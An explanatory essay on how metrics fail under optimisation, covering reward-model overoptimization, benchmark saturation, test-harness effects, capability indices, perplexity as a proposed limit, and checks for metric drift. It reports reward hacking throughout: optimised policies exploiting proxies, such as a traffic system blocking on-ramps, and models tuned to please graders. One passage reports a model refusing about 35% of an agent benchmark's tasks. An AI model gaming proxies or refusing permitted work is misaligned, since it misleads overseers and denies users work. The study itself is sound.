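A reward model is a learned metric that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, which often involves far more optimisation than choosing among 20 translations. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for the score given by one of the smaller models and tracked the score given by the larger one, called the "gold" reward.

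The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves for choosing the best of n answers and for reinforcement learning were approximately:

best of n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best of n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

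Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because their model of random error can't produce it on its own.

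The curve seems to be general, but its exact shape is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted GPT-4's judgments of their outputs, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well.

How much optimisation is worthwhile depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

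true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit. More comparisons raise it very slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and confirmed the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two curves.

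This theory explains why gains run out, but not why the true reward then falls. The proof that gains close to the limit are achievable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimising such an estimate does not lower the true reward on average. The true reward falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about the outputs that the optimisation finds.

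### Why ensembles help, and where they fail

If reward models make different mistakes, optimising for several at once should make each one harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

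combined score = mean − w × variance

where w sets the size of the penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model served as the gold reward. To imitate disagreement among human raters, the researchers also repeated the tests with 25% of the training labels reversed.

When the ensemble chose among up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods showed no fall in gold reward, but the mean did when labels were noisy, because one very high score can still raise it.

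In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the fall but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating the fall required a penalty 20 times as large, which also removed much of the gain.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. As reinforcement learning continued, the rank correlation between reward models fell, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

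This means agreement before optimisation had overstated how similar the reward models were. It also suggests that an ensemble needs members with different pretraining. On a summarisation task scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the original system 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. A separate LLM judge found more cases where optimisation had made the answers worse, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

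Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same feature. In a chatbot task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble about half were. Rewarding general quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual consistency made them shorter, with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty about outputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

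Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding members to an ensemble of reward models can't remove a bias the members share. As the ensemble grows, the result of optimising its mean score approaches the result of optimising the average reward model. That average equals the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but any shared bias remains in it.

### How much of the original correlation survives?

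Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, relate the correlation before optimisation to what a developer can expect afterwards. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its Pearson correlation, r, with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.

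A proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. A system optimised for average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but stopped the cars on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

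Their main theorem guarantees a minimum change in the true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here σ_proxy and σ_true are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new behaviour is from the old. It is calculated by squaring each outcome's new share, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1 from the total. It becomes very large when an outcome that used to be rare is now common.

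In the invented translation example, r is 0.85. At λ = 1, χ² is 0.97 and the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.147; it actually rises by 0.165. At λ = 0.5, made-up translations have risen from 1% to 49% of the output and χ² is 23.9. The theorem then guarantees only that quality falls by no more than about 0.046, and it falls by almost exactly that much. A correlation of 0.85 was therefore high enough for quality to improve under moderate optimisation, but not under strong optimisation.

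The formula suggests a remedy, which is to maximise the proxy minus σ_proxy√(1 − r²) × √χ². The weaker the original correlation, the larger the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the usual KL penalty with one based on χ², which grows much faster than KL when a rare outcome becomes common. They also compare how often each situation and action occurs, rather than only the choice of action in each situation, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, slightly smaller doses of insulin led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

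Here are their true rewards in four of the five environments, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

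Without a penalty, every proxy could be hacked. The χ² penalty prevented hacking in every setting and made a large difference for blood sugar, but for the chatbot its lead over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, and reported results at that strength. A developer who can't observe the true reward would need some gold judgements of the optimised system's outputs to make the same choice.

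## What happens when scores approach the top of a scale?

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together, or so near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. Range restriction then weakens its agreement with other benchmarks, as it does in any group of systems with similar scores. Near the top of a scale, wrong answer keys, leaked test items and differences in how testers run each model can also account for much of the remaining difference in scores.

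ARC-AGI, a series of three puzzle benchmarks run by the ARC Prize Foundation, has a clear case. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models with exactly 98.5% on the first benchmark. Here are five of them:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
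| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC-AGI-1 can't distinguish these models, although one of them is far behind the others on ARC-AGI-3. People were already near the top of ARC-AGI-1. The two who tried its original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Why high scores carry little information

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and 5% of its answer keys are wrong. A perfect system scores about 95%, because it "fails" the 25 items with wrong keys. Another system scores 93%. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

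√(0.93 × 0.07 / 500 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. A gap of 2 points is therefore well within what chance could produce, even though one of the systems is perfect.

Comparing the systems item by item helps. If the second system fails the same 25 items and ten others, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points and the gap is clearly real. But the comparison then depends on those ten items, and a few more faulty answer keys among them could change the result.

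Item response theory describes the same problem in terms of ability. An item's information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability. In the one-parameter formula used earlier for pairs of benchmarks, this information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

| Success rate | Information per item | Standard error of ability, 500 items | Points gained from 0.5 more ability |
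|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 7 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

500 items at a 95% success rate provide as much information as 95 items at 50%. This can be easy to miss because the standard error of the percentage for 500 items falls from 2.2 points at 50% to 1.0 at 95%. The score looks more precise, but it also responds much less to real improvement.

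### Wrong keys and leaked items

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose close to their ceiling in about five years. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Later gains were small, with 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 a year later, and companies then stopped reporting the benchmark. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If GPT-4.1 lost the point on every faulty question, those questions account for about two thirds of the 9.8% it got wrong.

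Developers have no common cutoff for saturation. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, saturated at 94%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath saturated at 98%. The relevant measure is a score's distance from the highest score a perfect system could get, which depends on the answer key's error rate.

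A score above this ceiling is a warning sign. In the 500-item example, only 475 answers in the key are correct, so a system that scores 98%, or 490 matches, must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 15 items. It may share a common misconception with the people who wrote the key, or it may have seen the key in training.

Leaked test items add fewer points near the top of a scale but matter more there. If 30% of the items have leaked and a system answers all of those correctly, a score that would have been 50% becomes 65%, and one that would have been 90% becomes 93%. Those 3 extra points could easily decide which of several leading systems comes first.

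The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench may be an example. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the release by the technology company noze, the score drops to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which a model could have read about in training. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder, so the 61-point drop is better read as an upper limit on the effect of that exposure than as an estimate of it.

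ARC Prize tries to prevent leaks by reporting top scores only on tasks that it doesn't publish, but it must then trust any company whose model it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic would have retained the private questions.

### The same model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a series of small games without explaining the rules or the goal. The model has to find out what its actions do and then complete each level. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a score of 100% means completing every level using no more actions than a human baseline.

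In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2, which presumably comes from an adapted setup because it is so much higher. If so, Fable leads by about 9 points with the standard setup, and Astra leads by about 2 with adapted ones. Since the games are the same, this is a method effect large enough to reverse the order of two of the strongest models available.

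The difference lies mostly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. These are the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

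| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores span 45 points with the standard setup, where more effort mostly helps, but only 3 points with the adapter, where "high" beats "max". Because almost every run with the adapter is already near the maximum, a researcher who had only the adapter column would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters for these games, even though it may still matter a good deal.

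A capped score also can't show how much better than people a model is. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that only matched the human baseline on every level would also score 100%.

Which setup is fairer depends on what the test is meant to measure. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures what a customer could get using the provider's own features. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued in July that the company's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so discarding it holds them back. The complaint is reasonable because an identical interface can still suit one company's models better than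 another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model.

The July comparison also shows how easily setups get mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.2% for Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's run appeared to move it from far behind to first. The comparison probably mixed different games as well as different setups. Zeng and colleagues list two official scores for Sol, 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones, and a score that "tripled" to 38.3% is consistent with the public figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports in September, including its own, also mixed setups when they compared Astra's 99.9%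 from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the standard setup.

More elaborate setups can change scores further. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of that score came from rerunning any game that scored below 80 at maximum effort and keeping the better result. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on a competition leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card, and attributes the result to many design choices together. Scores like these measure the whole system, not just the model.

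Safety features can lower a score in the same way. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the evaluators reported one result for the tasks Fable did alone and another for the mixture. A customer would get the mixture, but only the first result measures Fable's own ability.

### Code that passes the tests

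A success score can also keep rising while experts see less improvement. The best data come from programming, where automatic tests check whether a program works and a project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff reviewed the code by hand and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the projects. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The passing code was therefore useful, but much less finished than its test results implied.

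METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. Four maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by AI systems. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how noisy expert judgement is. To correct for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. The corrected approval rate was also rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, though METR is less certain of that trend.

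The AI systems in this study could not revise their code after a poor review, as a developer normally can. The gap might have been smaller if they could. Even so, a team can't assume that a rise in the test score means an equal rise in acceptable code.

The same tests also reject good solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that wasn't in the description, and others checked for features missing from the description. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were therefore flawed, not counting any in the part that OpenAI did not audit. OpenAI also found that leading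 models could recall the original fix or other specific details of some tasks, so a higher score might partly reflect memory.

Tests that reject good code put a ceiling on scores, as wrong answer keys do. Correcting those tests would raise the ceiling, but maintainers would still object to some of the code that passes, because other tests accept poor code.

Experts and users sometimes disagree with newer scores in the same way, although this evidence is less systematic. Mowshowitz found that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative despite its high benchmark results. He thinks the model is good at producing what an AI grader will value but bad at working out what the user wanted. Claude Fable 5.2 beats the older Opus 5.5 on many benchmarks, but he notes that Opus 5.5 still scores higher on two where a judge rates the finished work. Users' complaints are a selective sample, and a judge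 has its own biases, so neither observation proves that the benchmarks are wrong.

### What thermometers suggest about extending a scale

Once a benchmark is saturated, researchers need a harder one. But how can they know that the new benchmark continues the same scale if the old one no longer works in the range they need?

Thermometer makers once faced this problem, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer is useless in a potter's kiln because the mercury boils and the glass softens. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood introduced a pyrometer, a thermometer for very high temperatures, that used small pieces of clay. Clay shrinks permanently when fired, so he measured how far each piece would slide into a narrowing groove after heating.

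Wedgwood then used the expansion of a piece of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, assuming that the silver expanded at a constant rate up to red heat. This put the zero of his scale at 1,077.5 °F and made each of his degrees equal to 130 °F. On his scale, silver melted at 28 degrees, or about 4,700 °F, and cast iron at 130 degrees, or almost 18,000 °F. Silver actually melts at 1,763 °F, and cast iron at a little over 2,000 °F.

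Wedgwood's clay ranked hot objects reasonably well, but the temperature differences it gave were badly wrong. People discovered this without a trusted thermometer for that range, by trying other methods such as measuring the expansion of platinum and the amount of ice a hot object could melt. The results differed, but they were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's figures.

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a related test in the 1840s to choose between types of thermometer. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, which Chang calls comparability, so he didn't have to assume that any substance expands evenly. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had calibrated them, but diverged by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely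 even when Regnault changed the density of the air inside, so he preferred them. The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but passing it doesn't prove the type accurate, since all the instruments might share the same fault.

This history suggests two conditions for extending a scale:

1. The new measure must match the old one where both work.
2. Beyond that range, several new measures that work differently must agree with one another.

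Agreement between a new measure and the old one where their ranges overlap is not enough, because the new measure can drift beyond the overlap, as the mercury thermometers did above 100 °C. Agreement among several measures is not enough either, because they could agree on something other than the original construct.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to build such an extended scale for AI. It joins many benchmarks with item response theory, treating each benchmark somewhat like a single test item. In simplified form:

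expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method works even though few models have been tested on every benchmark.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model C was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. The index can now compare A with C, although they have no benchmark in common.

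The whole comparison depends on model B, which has the same role as Wedgwood's piece of silver. The link is weakest if B is close to the top of the old benchmark. A change from 50% to 52% moves the estimated capability by 0.08, but a change from 94% to 96% moves it by 0.43. Wrong answer keys make this worse. If they limit a perfect model to 95%, the formula gives it a capability of 2.9 on the old benchmark however capable it is, and makes the new benchmark look easier than it is. A good link therefore needs many models with middling scores on both benchmarks, so researchers have to introduce the new one before the old one saturates.

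The first condition is partly built into the index, because the calculation chooses the difficulties that best fit the overlapping scores. A good fit is real evidence only if it holds across many linking models, not just one or two. Regnault's test would be stricter, because it would compare versions of the index built from different benchmarks. Anthropic used the same method with its own mixture of internal and public benchmarks for Claude Mythos Preview. If two such versions ranked and spaced the same models alike, the choice of benchmarks would matter less.

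METR's time horizon is the obvious comparison for the second condition. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that both the index and the time horizon accelerated in 2024. The best score on the index began to grow 90% faster in April, and the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October. The two measures agree on the direction of the change and roughly on its date, but not on its size.

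Two metrics may not be able to agree on the size of an acceleration, because the size depends on the units. If the time horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four in equal periods, progress is accelerating in hours but constant in doublings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which is a sensible choice but not the only one. The index in Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* has a similar problem, since a different curve in the formula would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Units have meaning only by comparison. For example, *Capabilities Index* explains a year of progress, 0.6 units on one version of the scale, as about the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

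The uncertainty is also large compared with the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends almost twice as far above the score as below it. This would be expected if the model were near the top of several benchmarks, where results can rule out a lower capability more easily than a higher one. The index is therefore better evidence of which of two model generations is more capable than of the size of the gap between them or the order of close rivals.

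### Could perplexity be the yardstick?

Another way to avoid saturation is to measure how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct continuation a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

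In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and on safeguards that a company must show before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested measure was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A few days earlier, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models (models before any further training) predict the company's code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

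The proposal has several advantages. Text needs no answer key, so the test avoids answer-key errors. Every word is a test item, which makes random error tiny, and the test needs no human judge or elaborate setup. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, it has no maximum at the human level, which matters if the limits are to apply to systems more capable than people. A company can also measure a base model before turning it into an agent that could do harm.

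Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious for a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its systems through reinforcement learning, and the limit itself would cause perplexity to stop tracking capability. Companies would also have a reason to make the measured score look worse than it could be, which is Goodhart's law in reverse.

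The two thermometer conditions help separate the points in dispute. Under the first, perplexity should rank earlier base models in the same order as the benchmarks that worked for them. This is easy to check if the companies use the same text and measure perplexity in the same units. If each company tests on its own code, their results may differ because of the code rather than the models, much as two thermometers made with different glass can give different readings.

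In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That does not mean capability has grown seven times faster. Some of any text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows exactly where it is. If the floor is 0.8, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 removes half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.5, the same fall removes only a fifth. Perplexity scores don't bunch up near 100% as benchmark scores do, but their limit is also uncertain.

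Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one of several. A limit could apply as soon as either the base model reached a set perplexity or the finished system reached a set score on a capability index. Reinforcement learning would then raise the index score even if it left the base model's perplexity unchanged. The companies would still have to agree in advance on what to do when the two measures disagree, which is likely to happen exactly where there is no older scale to check either against.

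## How can a designer tell that a metric is becoming unreliable?

A designer can't tell from a metric's scores alone that it is becoming unreliable, because the scores can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. The designer therefore needs evidence from outside the metric, such as fresh human ratings, other metrics, and deliberately damaged outputs. The checks below miss different faults, so it is best to run all of them on each new generation of systems. The designer should also choose the alarm thresholds before seeing the results.

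### Rate the current best systems again

Old human ratings only show how well a metric scored old systems. The designer should collect outputs from the current best systems and a few weaker ones, and have several people rate them without knowing which system wrote which output. It helps to include some outputs that people rated in earlier years. If those averaged 80 last year and average 75 now, the raters have become stricter, and the designer must allow for this before concluding that the metric has become less reliable.

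The designer can then recalculate the metric's correlation, slope and residuals within bands of human ratings, as in the earlier residual check, keeping the bands equally wide. Half of the raters can be used to set the bands and the other half to measure agreement, so that the same rating errors don't affect both.

A flatter slope or larger residuals in the top band, compared with the lower bands or the same band a year earlier, are warning signs that the metric is becoming unreliable. A lower correlation alone is not enough, because it can result from ratings being bunched together, even within bands of equal width. This check misses any mistake that the raters share with the metric, such as overrating fluent text.

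### Put an interval on every correlation

Fresh ratings usually cover only a few top systems, so the resulting correlations are very uncertain. The standard interval uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10. With ten systems the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84. Converting these limits back gives correlations from 0.34 to 0.95.

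| Cases in each group | 95% interval around 0.80 | New correlation needed to establish a fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.05 or lower |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.51 or lower |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.67 or lower |

The last column compares two separate groups of equal size at the 5% significance level. If the correlation was 0.80 among last year's ten leaders, it would have to fall to about 0.05 among this year's ten before the designer could rule out chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.8 to 0.6 requires about 100 cases in each group. With ten systems, the absence of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence that the metric still works.

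There are more individual outputs than systems, but correlating scores across outputs measures item-level rather than system-level agreement. The outputs are also not independent, because several systems translate the same text. Instead of using the formula, the designer can repeatedly draw random sets of texts, each with all its translations, and see how much the correlation varies.

### Predict each metric from the others

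This check needs no new human ratings. The designer takes systems from a period when the metrics seemed trustworthy and fits a regression that predicts each metric's score from the others. For new systems, a large positive residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) suggests that the metric's score is inflated. Pombal and colleagues used such a regression in MINTADJUST to correct an inflated score, but here it only detects the inflation.

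Suppose 40 older translation systems give this formula, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 1.5:

predicted learned metric = 30 + 0.4 × overlap metric + 0.4 × LLM judge

| New system | Overlap metric | LLM judge | Predicted learned metric | Actual learned metric | Residual | Residual in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 55 | 80 | 84.0 | 85.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| G | 58 | 85 | 87.2 | 86.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
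| H | 54 | 82 | 84.4 | 90.0 | +5.6 | +3.7 |

System H should trigger the alarm. Three standard deviations is a sensible threshold here. Predicting all three metrics for three new systems gives nine residuals. If these were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed two standard deviations about a third of the time, but at least one would exceed three only about 2% of the time.

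A large residual shows that the metrics disagree, but not which one is wrong. The developer may have tuned H for the learned metric, or H's translations may be good in a way that the other two metrics don't measure. Someone has to read the translations with the largest residuals to find out.

Residuals can also rise when nothing is wrong with the metrics. In the earlier model, where quality has a standard deviation of 10 and each metric's error has one of 5, part of any high score is luck, so the best prediction of a system's lead over the average on one metric is 0.8 times its lead on the other. If a new generation of systems is 20 points better than the old average, scores on both metrics rise by 20 on average, but the predicted scores rise by only 16. Each metric then looks inflated by 4 points, although both work as before. Tuning for one metric instead produces positive residuals for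 that metric and negative residuals for the metrics it helps to predict.

Like MINTADJUST, the check misses inflation that all the metrics share.

### Keep a held-out metric of a different kind

A held-out metric is one the team never uses for training, selection or tuning. It should also work differently from the main metric, because another learned metric would probably share many of the main metric's errors. For example, the team could give German readers only the translation and ask them questions about what the Czech original says.

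Researchers often neglect to test whether a text is useful for a task. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) found in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that most if not all recent benchmarks for testing summary metrics overlooked this kind of usefulness.

The warning sign is a main metric that keeps rising while the held-out metric stalls or falls by more than chance would explain. A single poor result on the held-out metric is not enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch set for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. The index could still be ranking the models correctly, since even the best model can fall short of a fixed standard. It would be more worrying if the index rose over several generations of models while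 results on real work did not.

A held-out metric may itself be poor, especially on new material. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of summary metric correlated with human ratings at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. The team should test the held-out metric on the kind of text it will be used for.

Held-out metrics also become less reliable as teams use them for selection, such as when a team compares 20 versions of a system and releases the one with the highest held-out score. If the team records every such use, it can tell when it needs a new held-out metric.

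### Damage good outputs and check that the score falls

In a perturbation test, the designer adds a known error to an output and checks whether the score drops. The designer also makes harmless changes, which should barely affect the score. No one has to rate overall quality, because the added error makes the altered version worse than the original.

Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, ran such a test on 13 versions of common translation metrics. Three experts first reviewed language models' translations of 150 passages to see which errors matter to scholars. The researchers then introduced such errors one at a time into GPT-4o mini translations, for example by changing "duke" to "king". The final set had 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with an acceptable change, such as adding the Chinese characters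 after a name.

All the metrics passed an easy preliminary test, in which they scored the original above both a shuffled version and an unrelated translation. The smaller errors gave mixed results. These are the average falls in score for four of the metrics, standardised within each metric, where a higher number means a larger fall:

| Change | COMET | MetricX-24 | GEMBA-DA | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
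| Modern Chinese instead of English | 2.08 | −1.27 | 1.23 | 2.55 |
| Wrong pronoun | 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.53 | −0.32 |
| Missing subject | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Wrong title | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
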